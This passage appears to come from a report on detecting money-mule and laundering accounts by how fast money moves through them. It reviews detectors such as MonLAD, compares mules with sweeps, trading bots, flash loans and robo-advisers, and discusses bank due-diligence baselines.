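| 10:50 | −$7,050 | −$50 | Balanced | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At 10:05 the owner leaves $100 behind, which is within the tolerance, so the account counts as emptied. The $600 at 10:20 is too small to start a new cycle. The $2,000 payment at 10:36 is large, but it leaves $4,200 in the account, so the account's status does not change. The last payment takes out $50 more than came in, so the account held at least $50 before the record began.

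After fifty minutes, B is 2 and F is 4. If F is about equal to B, each large payment in goes straight out again. If B is small and F is much larger, the account collects many payments and empties in a few transfers, as a funnel account does. If both are large and F is larger, the account does some of both.

With a tolerance of $200, the account of the student who forwarded the teacher's money would not count as emptied, because she kept a $450 commission. Later payments would not register either while the commission stayed in the account, because the residual would never return to within $200 of its starting point.

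Sun and colleagues describe the tolerance as the minimum cost of evading the detector. In most of their tests they set it at 10,000 in the bank's currency, the same as the thresholds for the rise and the fall. An account that received 21,000 and paid out 12,000 would therefore count as emptied with 9,000 still in it. But 10,000 is a small sum for large launderers, since about 34.72 million passed through one of the accounts that MonLAD flagged.

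### How the program decides what is unusual

A bank still needs to know how many emptyings are too many. To decide this, Sun and colleagues use a second algorithm, AnoScore, which compares each account with the others. Its inputs are B, the number of emptyings, and F − B, the number of counted payments in beyond one per emptying.

AnoScore first groups accounts that have the same B. Within each group it takes the 2 percent with the highest F − B and fits a curve to them using a formula statisticians apply to rare extremes. It flags an account if, according to the curve, fewer than 5 percent of that top group would score as high. It then does the same with the two counts swapped, and also flags accounts that are high on both.

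If the curve fits well, AnoScore flags about one account in a thousand (5 percent of 2 percent) in each group, even at a bank with no mules. The score finds the accounts that empty most unusually, and only the argument about freezing connects them with crime.

Most of MonLAD's value probably lies in its counts, because its scoring method, AnoScore, seems to add little. Sun and colleagues compared AnoScore with six standard ways of finding outliers, using Czech bank data into which they had inserted artificial extreme cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, AnoScore averaged 0.744 and the best of the others averaged 0.742. Two of the standard methods did better than AnoScore on accounts that stood out only by how often they emptied.

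### Tests on a bank and on WeChat

The main test used 47.44 million transfers among 8.77 million accounts at an unnamed bank, from August 7 to 13, 2017. Sun and colleagues had no complete list of the bank's mule accounts, so they inserted 200 artificial ones. In one version, each artificial account was emptied four times, after 500 payments each time, and in another it was emptied 1,000 times, after a single payment each time. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

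MonLAD outperformed every method it was compared with. Its F1 score was at least 68 percent higher on accounts that collect many payments before emptying. FlowScope scored nearly as well on accounts that forward each payment, but MonLAD was nearly four times as fast.

These scores are probably too high. Before inserting the artificial mules, Sun and colleagues removed every account that MonLAD had already flagged in the real data, so any honest customers it had wrongly flagged could not count as false alarms. Suppose MonLAD found all 200 mules but also flagged 800 honest accounts. Its precision would be 20 percent and its F1 score 0.33. If the 800 were removed beforehand, its precision would be close to 100 percent and its F1 score close to 1. The removal did not help the rival programs in the same way, since the removed accounts were the ones MonLAD had flagged.

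The artificial mules also behaved as the theory predicts, each sending on everything it received, at random times during the week. The test shows that MonLAD can find accounts that empty often among millions of others, but not that real mules empty their accounts this way or do so quickly.

Twelve real accounts provide better evidence. Manual checks had identified them as laundering accounts, and MonLAD flagged all twelve. They lie close together on its two counts, near an account whose payments in outnumbered its payments out by more than a thousand to one. They were collectors, and they show more about how such accounts gathered money and were emptied than about how fast each payment left. Sun and colleagues do not explain how the checkers came to examine these twelve, how many accounts MonLAD flagged in total or how many mules it missed, so readers cannot calculate its precision or recall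 on real cases.

Sun and colleagues also ran MonLAD on a week of transfers among millions of users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. They checked the user profiles of 30 of the most suspicious accounts and concluded that these were suspected laundering accounts. That is encouraging, but the suspicions were not confirmed, and the researchers do not mention checking ordinary accounts in the same way for comparison.

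The case also depends on honest accounts rarely emptying, and there is little direct evidence for this. Sun and colleagues examined two accounts chosen at random from those MonLAD had classed as normal. One had emptied three times in the week and the other never. Because MonLAD had already sorted the accounts, these two were bound to look different from the flagged ones.

### Payroll, card bills and company accounts

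Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some ordinary customers empty their accounts regularly. An employee may move her salary elsewhere or pay off a credit card on payday. Companies use some accounts to settle bills many times a day. If the program adds up emptyings over a long period, these customers can reach a high B without doing anything unusual.

To address this, the paper introduces MonLAD-W, which counts emptyings within separate one-hour windows and scores each account by its busiest hour. The paper compares two accounts that had identical counts over the whole period, with B at 8 and F − B at 1. One went through a cycle about every half day. The other did almost all of its emptying within a single hour, and each cycle took less than five minutes. In the busiest hour, B was 1 for the slower account and 7 for the faster one. MonLAD-W flagged only the faster account, which had been active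 on a single day and had been missed by the original version.

The one-hour window should handle payday transfers well. Someone moving her salary is unlikely to do it more than once in an hour, so her busiest hour has a B of 1. The window should help much less with company accounts, because a firm that settles bills every few minutes will still have a high count in an hour.

It also misses some mules. Someone who forwards one stolen payment and is never used again has a B of 1 in her busiest hour, the same as the customer moving her salary. MonLAD-W counts an emptying in the hour when it happens, whether the money arrived five minutes or three weeks before. Because it measures how often an account empties in an hour, it reveals a short dwell time only when the account empties repeatedly. Neither of the teacher's two mules would stand out if they handled only his money. To catch them, a bank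 would have to measure how long each payment stayed in the account.

### Later detectors

*How money flow statistics can be used to detect money laundering activity* (Ionescu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviews several detectors that build on the same traits and also use timing. FlowScope ignores dates, but CubeFlow divides the record into time slots and compares the money entering and leaving an account within each slot. SMoTeF checks the order of payments and discards any chain in which money would have had to leave an account before it arrived. DenseFlow, designed for Ethereum, gives extra weight to accounts that take part in sudden surges of transfers.

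Ionescu also describes tests of FlowScope and CubeFlow in which researchers inserted laundering accounts that kept almost none of the money, much as Sun and colleagues did. Success in these tests shows that the programs can find accounts that pass on nearly all their money. The programs may do worse if real launderers leave more money behind or wait before moving it.

*MPOCryptoML* (2025) applies the idea to cryptocurrency, scoring accounts on whether they send out nearly the same amount as they receive and on how close together the two sides are in time. Its time measure compares the length of the period between an account's first and last payments in with the length of the period between its first and last payments out. An account that received everything on one day in January and sent everything out on one day in June would look like a rapid intermediary because the two periods are similar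 in length, even though it held the money for five months. The measure also needs to include the gap between receipt and payment.

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) combines flow measures with other features of the payment network as inputs to a model trained on labeled cases. The model can learn how much weight to give pass-through, but it depends on the labels. This is probably more sensible than expecting flow measures to identify launderers by themselves, since a trained model can learn from honest accounts that empty quickly, provided its training data include them.

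### From launderers to software

None of these calculations uses the account holder's motive. B and F depend only on the size and order of the payments, so software that spends money as soon as it arrives should leave the same trace as a mule, even if nobody is hiding anything or trying to move the money before a freeze.

Suppose an accumulating AI sells a service for $60, receives 40 payments an hour, and spends the whole $2,400 on computing power at the end of each hour. With the thresholds in the table, the seventeenth payment each hour would take the residual past $1,000. The program would count that payment and the 23 after it, then record one emptying. After a day, B would be 24 and F would be 576. The account would look to the bank much like a busy funnel account, because it would collect many small payments and empty completely every hour, day and night.

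People who think fast pass-through gives an account away would expect the bank to notice this without knowing that an AI was involved. But if the AI spent each $60 the moment it arrived, the money's dwell time would be even shorter, yet the residual would never rise above $60 and MonLAD would record no emptyings.

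## The case that fast movement is ordinary: sweeps, trading bots and robo-advisers

FlowScope and MonLAD look for accounts that fill up and then empty. Many lawful accounts do this on purpose, because idle money earns little and the owner can usually put it to better use. People who think fast movement is ordinary see a short dwell time as a sign of well-managed cash, and software increasingly does this work.

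The largest American payments also move quickly. Copic (2026), in *Assessing whether stablecoin velocity translates into economic impact*, divided the value of transfers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, by the reserves that banks held at the Fed. The result for the last quarter of 2025 was 93.84. That quarter had 92 days, so a dollar of reserves stayed with one bank for about a day on average. For comparison with stablecoins, Copic also gives a velocity of 1.65 for cash and checking deposits. The official series behind that number divides GDP at an annual rate by the money stock, so the equivalent for one quarter is about 0.4. However, banks make Fedwire payments on behalf of millions of customers, so the Fedwire average is weak evidence of how fast any one customer's money moves.

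### Accounts that a bank empties every day

A zero-balance account is one that the bank returns to zero at the end of each day by agreement with the customer. Suppose a water company has a collection account for each of 40 towns and one main account. Every evening the bank's software moves the day's receipts from the 40 accounts into the main one, so the finance staff can pay suppliers or repay a loan from a single balance. The arrangement also works in reverse, so a payroll account can stay at zero until wages are due, when the bank moves in exactly the amount needed.

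A town's account collects $100,000 at an even rate between 9:00 and 17:00, and the bank then empties it. The money stays between zero and eight hours, or four hours on average. The balance averages $50,000 over those eight hours and is zero for the other sixteen, so the average for the day is $16,667. Turnover is 100,000 ÷ 16,667, or 6 a day, and the pass-through ratio is 1.0.

In the teacher example, the two mules held his money for 40 and 35 minutes, while the water company sends out only an eighth of its money within an hour of receiving it. A bank could therefore tell them apart with a one-hour limit, but not with a 24-hour limit, because all of the company's money leaves within a day.

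MonLAD would have more trouble. If 2,000 customers a day each paid a $50 bill by bank transfer, the water company's account would receive 2,000 payments and make one. With the $1,000 thresholds used earlier, the program would count 1,980 payments in and one emptying each day. The twelve laundering accounts that MonLAD flagged had the same lopsided pattern. Sun and colleagues illustrate a suspicious account with a graph of its balance, which climbs in repeated spikes and drops each time the holder sends everything out. A graph of the water company's balance would look much the same, with one spike for every working day.

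Some sweeps send money out in the evening and bring it back in the morning. Suppose a firm keeps $2 million at its bank, which moves the money into an overnight investment at 17:00 and returns it at 8:00. After 30 days the account has paid out $60 million and received $60 million, although the firm has bought nothing. Its average balance is $750,000, so turnover is 80 for the month, or 2.7 a day, and the mean dwell time is nine hours.

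Brokers run a similar service for investors. If an investor sells shares for $20,000 and doesn't reinvest the cash by the end of the day, the broker moves it to a money-market fund or to deposit accounts at partner banks, where it earns interest. The broker moves the cash back when she buys something. The money leaves her brokerage account within hours but may stay at a partner bank for months. That bank usually holds many investors' cash in one account in the broker's name, so its records contain only the daily net movement for all of them.

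The consolidated view removes most of this activity because the money has the same owner before and after the sweep. In the overnight example, the $120 million of payments in and out falls to zero. The method is less reliable if the water company's 40 accounts belong to 40 subsidiaries. Each subsidiary is a separate legal owner, so the evening transfer is a payment from one company to another, and the bank has to use the agreement that set up the sweep to recognize it as one.

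### A bot that trades around the clock

Suppose a trading bot holds $10,000 in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The market is open 24 hours a day, and the bot trades the whole sum 200 times a day at equal intervals. Each trade swaps one dollar token for another, so the bot always holds $10,000 and pays out $2 million a day. Its turnover is 200 a day, and the mean stay is 24 hours divided by 200, or 7.2 minutes.

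The result is the same if the bot alternates between buying and selling ether. It then makes 100 purchases a day and holds dollars only half the time, so it pays out $1 million from an average cash balance of $5,000. In both cases the pass-through ratio is 1.0, apart from any profit or loss.

The bot therefore moves money about five times as fast as the quicker of the two mules. But it receives something of equal value for each payment, whereas a mule passes the money on and keeps a commission. A record of only the money side of each trade doesn't show this difference.

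The owner's bank would see almost none of the trading. If he sends $10,000 to a broker or exchange and withdraws $10,400 a year later, his bank records one payment out and one payment in. The 73,000 trades in between appear only on the books of the broker or exchange. For American shares, even the broker's bank sees payments that total less than the trades, because a clearing house sets each broker's purchases against its sales before any money moves. An accumulating AI that reinvested through a broker would be just as hard for its owner's bank to observe.

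Cryptocurrency exchanges that hold customers' coins also record trades on internal ledgers. Batra, Zevin and colleagues (2026), in *Stablecoin Payments*, a study by Boston Consulting Group and the data firm Allium, found about $400 billion of stablecoin deposits into such exchanges in 2025. Over almost the same period, customers made about $25 trillion of ordinary purchases and sales there, some 60 times as much. The comparison is rough, since coins deposited in earlier years also trade and some trades don't involve stablecoins.

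A decentralized exchange is a program running on a blockchain, and every step of a trade on it is public. *The Anatomy of Stablecoin Transactions* (Schär, Kosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who swaps 100 USDC, a popular dollar stablecoin, for PayPal's equivalent. The program moves her USDC into a shared pool of coins, the pool sends her the PayPal coins, and the program logs the price. This one trade produces at least three public entries, two of which are transfers of money.

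These records also show that honest traders can have a reason to hurry. The argument that speed gives a launderer away relies on the threat of a freeze, but a trader who waits may lose a good price. Ethereum users can pay a tip to have a transaction processed sooner. Schär and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the average tip on stablecoin trades through exchange programs was about three and a half times that on simple transfers. A few very large tips raise that average, but the typical tip on trades that included one was still about 50 percent higher. Traders would have little reason to pay this much more unless minutes or seconds mattered to them.

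### Flash loans, where money stays for no time at all

A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. This is possible because blockchains such as Ethereum can bundle several operations so that either all of them happen or none do, as Schär and colleagues describe. The lender needs no collateral because if the borrower's program cannot repay, the whole bundle fails and the loan never takes place.

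Suppose ether is slightly cheaper on one exchange than on another. In one transaction, a program does the following:

1. It borrows $1,000,000 in stablecoins.
2. It spends the $1,000,000 on ether at the cheaper exchange.
3. It sells the ether at the other exchange for $1,003,000.
4. It repays the loan with a $500 fee, or $1,000,500.
5. It sends the remaining $2,500 to its owner.

The program has received $2,003,000 and paid out $2,003,000, so its pass-through ratio is 1.0. All five transfers have the same timestamp, so the mean dwell time is zero. Turnover is undefined because its denominator, the average balance, is zero. No mule can move money faster, yet the program has only narrowed a price difference. Thieves have also used flash loans to exploit faults in lending programs, and their loans would give the same results on all three measures.

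### Robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are as automated as trading bots but usually much slower. Suppose a customer has $60,000 with a robo-adviser that aims to keep 60 percent in share funds and 40 percent in bond funds. She adds $500 on the first of each month, and the software invests it the next day, $300 in shares and $200 in bonds. All of the cash leaves after one day, so the pass-through ratio for the month is 1.0 and the cash balance turns over 30 times.

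Those figures cover only the cash on its way into the funds. Some robo-advisers also keep a fixed share of each portfolio in cash. If hers kept 3 percent, or $1,800, the implied stay would rise to 109 days, for the same reason as in the $9,000 example.

The software also rebalances. If shares rise by 10 percent, her share funds are worth $39,600 out of $63,600, or 62 percent. The software sells $1,440 of shares and buys bonds to return to 60 percent. It could instead put her next five deposits into bonds, which would have almost the same effect without selling anything. Four such sales in a year would come to $5,760, about 9 percent of the portfolio, which implies that money stays in a fund for about 11 years.

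Tax-loss harvesting adds trading. Suppose a bond fund that cost her $24,000 has fallen to $22,000. The software sells it, records a $2,000 loss that she can set against taxable gains, and puts the $22,000 into a similar fund. In the United States she cannot claim the loss if she buys the same investment or a nearly identical one within 30 days before or after the sale, so the software has to choose a different fund or wait. A year with one such switch and four rebalancing sales would have portfolio turnover of about 44 percent and an average holding period of about 2.3 years.

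Real customers hold different funds and trade at different rates, but these differences do not change the conclusion much. Even if the software replaced the entire portfolio every month, money would stay for about 30 days, 180 times as long as it stays in the water company's account.

The table compares these invented accounts with the second mule in the teacher's example. In the last row, the pass-through ratio counts the customer's withdrawals, and turnover counts sales of funds.

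| Account | Pass-through ratio | Mean stay | Turnover per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mule | 1.0 | 35 minutes | 41 |
| Water company, emptied daily | 1.0 | 4 hours | 6 |
| Firm with overnight investment | 1.0 | 9 hours | 2.7 |
| Trading bot | About 1.0 | 7.2 minutes | 200 |
| Flash-loan program | 1.0 | Zero | No finite value |
| Robo-adviser, cash only | 1.0 | 1 day | 1 |
| Robo-adviser, whole portfolio, rebalancing only | 0 | About 11 years | 0.0002 |

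The pass-through ratio again does not single out the mule. Mean stay and turnover separate the mule from the sweeps and the robo-adviser, but the bot and the flash-loan program move money even faster, so a bank that flagged the fastest accounts first would flag those two before the mule.

### Separating machines from people

Stablecoins offer a rare chance to see how much fast, automated movement there is, because their transfers are public. The card company Visa publishes a dashboard that tries to separate ordinary payments from the rest, using data from Allium. It works in three main ways:

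- Allium has labeled more than three million addresses with their probable owner or use, such as an exchange or a known bot. Visa leaves many of these categories out of its adjusted total.
- Visa counts only the largest stablecoin transfer in each transaction. The flash loan above involves five transfers worth $4,006,000 altogether, and Visa would count $1,003,000.
- For unlabeled addresses, Visa leaves out any that sent more than 1,000 transactions or more than $10 million in 30 days.

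Visa uses the category "Short-Term Routing" for money that passes through an address in a short time, and gives treasury sweeps, a routine form of cash management, as a typical example. A bank's mule detector would flag the same pass-through as a warning sign.

The limits of 1,000 transactions and $10 million measure how active an address is, not how fast money moves through it. The bot with $10,000 would reach both after five days. An investor who held $500 million and moved $11 million a month would also exceed the $10 million limit, although his money stays for years. The second mule, who received and spent $8,550 once, would stay well under both limits, and his payment could count as ordinary.

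The filters remove most of the volume. According to DL News' *Visa says tens of billions of dollars of stablecoin transactions aren’t organic*, Visa's method cut the total for April 30, 2024 from more than $75 billion to just over $8 billion. *Making sense of stablecoins* (Sheffield, 2024, updated 2025), by Visa's head of crypto, reports that filtering cut 30-day volume from $3.9 trillion to $817.5 billion. Batra and colleagues started with $62 trillion for all of 2025. They removed about $50 trillion as bots, likely bots and internal transfers, then $7.5 trillion as intermediate steps, which left $4.2 trillion.

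The most recent estimate, from Curtis (2026) in *Who actually trades stablecoins on a DEX*, covers only decentralized exchanges. Curtis grouped addresses by how often they trade, on how many days and in how many places, and found that machines accounted for about 65 percent of stablecoin volume on average over the 18 months to June 2026. On Ethereum and compatible blockchains, about 7,200 of 4.3 million addresses, or 0.17 percent, handled 63 percent of the volume in June 2026. The busiest addresses traded on 26 to 28 days a month, while individuals traded on two or three.

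| Estimate | What it covers | Share removed or attributed to machines |
|---|---|---|
| DL News, on Visa's filter | All stablecoin transfers, one day in April 2024 | 89 percent |
| Sheffield | All stablecoin transfers, 30 days | 79 percent |
| Batra and colleagues | All stablecoin transfers, 2025 | 81 percent, including internal transfers |
| Curtis | Trades on decentralized exchanges, January 2025 to June 2026 | About 65 percent |

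The first three figures are not independent, since all of them use Allium's data and the same limits on transactions and volume. They also include transfers that could have been made without a bot. An analyst quoted by DL News cited a single $9 billion transfer in 2021 as an example of exchanges moving coins between their own wallets. Curtis works for Crystal Intelligence, which sells blockchain analysis. Her method partly guarantees the result that machines trade more often than people, because it uses frequent trading as one of the signs that an address is a machine. It would probably classify a bot that traded once a week as a person.

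Analysts also disagree on the total. The Full FX's *BIS*, which covers the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, gives about $28 trillion of stablecoin transactions for 2025. The data firm Artemis counted $33 trillion, according to Investor.bg's *Трансакциите със стейбълкойни покориха нов рекорд от 33 трлн. долара*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg story. Batra and colleagues removed $50 trillion, more than either total.

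The Artemis figures suggest that how a coin is used affects how fast it moves. USDC accounted for $18.3 trillion of transactions with about $75 billion of coins in circulation, while its larger rival USDT accounted for $13.3 trillion with $187 billion. Dividing transactions by coins in circulation gives annual turnover of about 244 for USDC and 71 for USDT, or mean stays of 1.5 and 5 days. Anthony Yim, a co-founder of Artemis, explained that traders on decentralized platforms use the same USDC dollar repeatedly, while people tend to hold USDT for payments and savings. The calculation uses year-end supply, which had grown during the year, so the true average stays were probably somewhat shorter.

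### Objections to the filters

The filters drew criticism as soon as Visa published its figures. A CoinDesk (2024) opinion piece asked why Visa was so concerned about bot trading and what it regarded as a valid use. Nick van Eck, co-founder of the stablecoin company Agora, told DL News that the method left out trading firms, "which are entirely legitimate businesses". Austin Campbell, who teaches at Columbia Business School, thought the method made sense for measuring payments between people but not for measuring all the money that changes hands.

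Visa does not claim that the excluded activity is harmful. Sheffield calls automated trading and market making (standing ready to buy and sell at quoted prices) vital to decentralized finance. Curtis notes that bots keep prices consistent between exchanges and make trading cheaper for everyone. The filters' builders and critics therefore agree that fast, automated money movement is mostly ordinary business, but disagree about whether to count it as payments.

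Schär and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Nobody has a list of which transfers were really payments, so an analyst cannot check a filter against the truth, and moving the limits may change the answer. They look only at how each transaction is built, without guessing at owners or motives. Among 141 million Ethereum transactions in 2025 that involved three stablecoins, 68.4 percent contained only a single transfer. The others bundled several operations and contained about 60 percent of all the transfers, so treating every transfer as a separate payment would be wrong about six times in ten. Complexity does not measure automation, though, because a person who swaps coins through a phone app produces a complex transaction, and a bot can send a simple one.

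Batra and colleagues found $400 billion going into exchanges but only about $5 billion coming out. They attribute the gap to customers leaving their coins there to trade, but the transaction limit in their filter may also have distorted the totals. An exchange pays thousands of customers from a few wallets, and the filter is designed to remove any wallet that makes 1,000 transactions in 30 days.

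The filters are also weak evidence that fast transfers are lawful, because they don't test for crime. Batra and colleagues treat rapid cycles of money in and out as a sign of trading, and classify ambiguous transfers as investment or trading rather than payments. A launderer who passed stablecoins through ten addresses in an hour could be classed with market makers. The figures show that quick, automated movement is very common on blockchains, but not what share of it is lawful.

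### Known owners and stated purposes

The best reply to this argument is that each of these systems has a known owner and a stated purpose. The bank runs the water company's sweep under an agreement that names both accounts. A broker has to identify the customers whose bots trade through it. A robo-adviser's contract sets out what its software may do with the customer's money. A bank can use this information to set aside the transfers it already understands and investigate the rest.

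Suppose a launderer registers a company, opens two accounts and signs up for a nightly sweep. If the bank exempts those accounts from its checks altogether, he can use them to avoid detection. If it excludes only the transfers between them, the sweep doesn't help him, because the money still has to leave the company to reach anyone else, and the bank can measure how long the company held it. The same applies to a broker, where the bank can compare what a customer sends with what comes back.

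Knowing who owns an account doesn't guarantee that its transfers are legitimate. The student who forwarded the teacher's money had also opened her account in her own name, and she believed she had a job. She differs from the water company because nothing the bank knows about her explains a $9,000 payment from a stranger. This is a sound defense of the bank's methods, but it means that speed alone is not enough to expose an account.

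The reply is much weaker on a blockchain. Curtis identifies the trading firm Wintermute as the second-largest stablecoin trader on the Solana blockchain and also on Ethereum and related blockchains, where it trades more than $13 billion a month. In each case the largest trader is an anonymous address. She notes that a bot could belong to a major firm or to one person with a laptop, and the public record does not include the owner's name or reasons. Some owners could still be identified later, because about 15% of the money that the busiest bots send out goes to deposit addresses at named exchanges, most of which have to know who their customers are.

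## The case for judging speed against the customer's expected business

A bank that knows who owns an account and what it is for can estimate how fast money should move through it. Some people think a bank can learn nothing from speed until it compares the actual speed with that estimate. A payroll company that pays out its clients' wages within a day is doing its job, while one that keeps them for a month probably isn't. American bank examiners and many of the world's largest banks lean toward this view. They have published instructions and arguments for it but have not published tests of it.

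### What examiners and large banks want

The American reporting rule already includes a test of whether a payment is of a type in which the customer would "normally be expected to engage". The FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* (2018) tells banks to form that expectation when the customer opens the account and then use it as "a baseline against which suspicious transactions are identified".

Banks ask higher-risk customers for more information. A bank may ask a higher-risk business for financial statements, the source of its funds, its main customers and suppliers, and the volume of domestic and foreign payments it expects. For a lower-risk customer, the bank may rely on what it can infer from the type of person and account, so a student may never have to estimate how much she will receive. The bank's expectation for most personal accounts is therefore a guess based on similar people.

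The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) that banks should study who customers are and how they behave as well as their payments, possibly including the device and internet address they use to log in. The group complains that banks report activity merely because they cannot fully verify that it is legitimate. It cites Germany, where the authorities passed on only 15.3 percent of 337,186 reports to the police and prosecutors. Of the forwarded cases that received feedback, 95 percent ended without a prosecution.

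The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) criticizes imprecise older rules as a "drag net". The group expects that some activity banks used to treat as suspicious will turn out to be ordinary once they know more about the customer. It also wants analysts to be able to ask the customer what a payment was for, perhaps through a branch manager or call center.

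These banks pay for the analysts, so they have a reason to want fewer alerts. The German figures support their complaint that many reports produce no results, but not the further claim that reports based on a fuller picture of the customer would produce results more often.

### Comparing an account with its own past

A bank can divide the account's latest figure by its usual one:

change in speed = this week's turnover ÷ average weekly turnover over the previous 26 weeks

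The account that received $9,000 and sent on $8,900 had a turnover of 7.7 that week. If its turnover had previously averaged 0.2 a week, the change is 7.7 ÷ 0.2, or about 39. A payroll company with a turnover of 15 every week has a change of 1, although its money moves about twice as fast.

The comparison detects sudden changes, so a launderer can avoid it by raising an account's turnover gradually. If turnover grows by 10 percent a week, after 39 weeks it is 41 times its starting level, but the measured change never exceeds 2.9 because the average rises too.

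An account's activity can also be abnormal from its first day. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* warns that "monitoring accounts purely based on historical activity can be misleading", and gives the example of a check-cashing business. Such a business exchanges cash for checks, so it should withdraw cash from its bank. If it instead deposits large amounts of cash every week, its history looks steady, and only a comparison with other check cashers would show that the money is flowing the wrong way.

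### Comparing an account with its peers

For this comparison the bank needs a group of similar customers:

peer rank = number of peers with lower turnover ÷ number of peers

Suppose a bank has 2,000 student accounts, and 1,990 of them have a weekly turnover below 7.7. A student account with a turnover of 7.7 ranks above 99.5 percent of its group. If the bank also serves 400 payroll companies, and only 60 of them have a turnover below 7.7, a payroll company with the same turnover ranks above 15 percent of its group. A rule that flags the top 1 percent of each group would flag the student but not the company.

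The choice of peer group therefore determines the result. According to the Wolfsberg Group, banks usually sort customers by type, industry and risk, using information collected when the customer joined and updated only at reviews. A café that has become an online wholesaler may still be grouped with cafés. The Wolfsberg Group would prefer banks to keep regrouping customers by what they do now, and it mentions k-means, an algorithm that sorts accounts into a chosen number of groups by placing each account in the group with the nearest average.

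However, regrouping accounts by behavior can hide the very change that should draw attention to a customer. If the bank sorted accounts by turnover alone, the student would move into the same group as the payroll companies, and her rank would drop from 99.5 percent to about 15 percent. The Wolfsberg Group suggests combining behavior with known facts about the customer, which should prevent this as long as the bank never groups personal accounts with companies.

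### Comparing an account with its stated purpose

The bank can also start from what the customer said the account was for. If the account ends the month empty, the link between turnover and mean stay gives an expected speed:

expected turnover = window ÷ expected stay

departure from purpose = actual turnover ÷ expected turnover

Suppose a payroll company tells its bank that it collects wages from clients two days before payday. Over 30 days, the expected turnover is 30 ÷ 2, or 15. An actual turnover of 14 gives a departure of 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93, which needs no explanation. If the money left after an hour on average, turnover would be 720 and the departure 48. If it stayed for ten days, turnover would be 3 and the departure 0.2, and the bank would have reason to ask why the company was holding its clients' wages for so long. Under the other two views, slow money would not be a warning sign.

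A bank may have to guess how long a customer's money should stay in the account. The information the FFIEC suggests collecting from higher-risk businesses includes how much money they expect to move, but not how long they expect to keep it. The bank could infer this from the type of business, but its judgment of whether the speed fits the account's purpose would then depend partly on what is normal for similar businesses.

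Businesses also change, but banks have no general duty to update a customer's details on a schedule. They usually do so when monitoring turns up something new. Activity that doesn't match the file is a common sign that the file is out of date, but it is also a sign of laundering, so an analyst has to find out which explanation is right. The FFIEC expects the bank's compliance officer or senior management to approve most changes to the expected figure, so analysts should not be able to settle the question by simply raising it.

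People do most of this work. OCBC's mule model uses 280 characteristics, of which 263 concern transactions and only 15 describe the customer and accounts. Zhang and colleagues' examples of those 15 include age, country of residence and length of time with the bank, but not occupation or expected income. If other banks' models are similar, analysts mostly consider the customer's purpose after an alert, when they open the file. Knowing the purpose can then save an innocent customer from a report, but the analyst has already spent time on the alert.

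### Scoring a sequence of weeks

Some researchers look at the order of an account's fast and slow weeks. In 2025, Gaurav Jambhrunkar and three colleagues published MuleTrack, a system for finding mules on India's instant-payment network, the Unified Payments Interface. It assigns each week of an account's life a state, such as normal or dormant, and fits a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

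Ahmad and Deodhar borrowed the idea of weekly states to describe accounts in their Indian data. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. They calculate two numbers for each week of an account's history. One is relative velocity, presumably the week's activity compared with the account's usual level. The other is credit share, the part of the activity that consists of money coming in.
2. They find the deciles of both numbers across the whole population. Deciles are the nine values that divide a ranked list into ten equal parts.
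3. They give each week a state according to where its numbers fall. A week with unusually high relative velocity is a high-velocity week, and one in which money moves mostly in one direction is a directional-flow week. Other weeks are dormant or normal.

The states don't depend on whether investigators had confirmed the account as a mule. Relative velocity, if it has the meaning suggested above, compares the account with its own past, and the deciles compare it with other accounts, but neither comparison uses the account's purpose.

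An analyst would usually turn the states into a score by fitting two Markov chains, one to ordinary accounts and one to known mules, by counting how often each state follows another. The table gives invented probabilities for a two-state version.

| This week | Next week | Ordinary accounts | Mule accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Normal | High-velocity | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| High-velocity | Normal | 0.9 | 0.2 |
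| High-velocity | High-velocity | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose two accounts each have three high-velocity weeks out of seven. In the first account they come in a row, so the sequence is normal, high, high, high, normal, normal, normal. Multiplying the probabilities of the six week-to-week transitions gives 0.0184 for a mule and 0.00073 for an ordinary customer, so a mule is about 25 times as likely to produce this sequence. In the second account the high-velocity weeks alternate with normal ones. An ordinary customer is just as likely to produce this sequence as the first, but for a mule the probability is only 0.00051. The ratio is 0.7, which is slight evidence that the customer is not a mule.

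The order of the weeks adds information, because a total or an average over the seven weeks would be the same for these accounts. It does little to catch a mule whom criminals use only once. In this example, one high-velocity week with three normal weeks on either side has a ratio of 0.18, because that pattern is common among people who have just bought a car. Weekly states, like any seven-day window, also don't show what happened within the week.

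### A mule and a genuine customer in India

Ahmad and Deodhar used their states for illustration and did not score accounts with them. They plotted 24 weeks of activity for one confirmed mule and one genuine account. The mule was in a high-velocity or high-outflow state in most weeks. It alternated between high-velocity weeks and weeks when money moved mainly one way, was briefly dormant at times, and ended with an unbroken run of high-velocity weeks. The genuine account was normal in most weeks and returned to normal after each occasional departure.

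Genuine customers can be expected to have occasional fast weeks. If the top tenth of all weeks counts as high-velocity, the average account will have 2.4 such weeks out of 24. A bank that flagged every high-velocity week would eventually flag nearly everyone, but a long run of them is harder to explain by chance.

The two accounts were chosen to illustrate a point, so they cannot show how common either path is. The method may also partly explain how the mule's path ends. Ahmad and Deodhar cut each mule's history one day before investigators concluded their case, so the last weeks probably include whatever caught the investigators' attention. The plot does not show that the pattern was visible early enough to stop much of the money.

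Their data do support looking at the pattern of activity instead of its amount. The median mule had 1,196 transactions, compared with 1,987 for the median genuine account. Part of the gap may come from cutting off the mules' histories at the investigation, but a bank that looked only at its busiest customers would have missed many of the mules.

### A new account

An account with no past has no usual speed to compare with, so a model such as OCBC's has to rely on other characteristics.

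A very new account can be just as hard to judge. Suppose a bank divides average daily activity over the last 7 days by the daily average over the last 180 days, and counts the days before the account opened as zero. Every account that opened a week ago then has a ratio of 180 ÷ 7, or about 26, whether its owner has received a first salary or the proceeds of a fraud.

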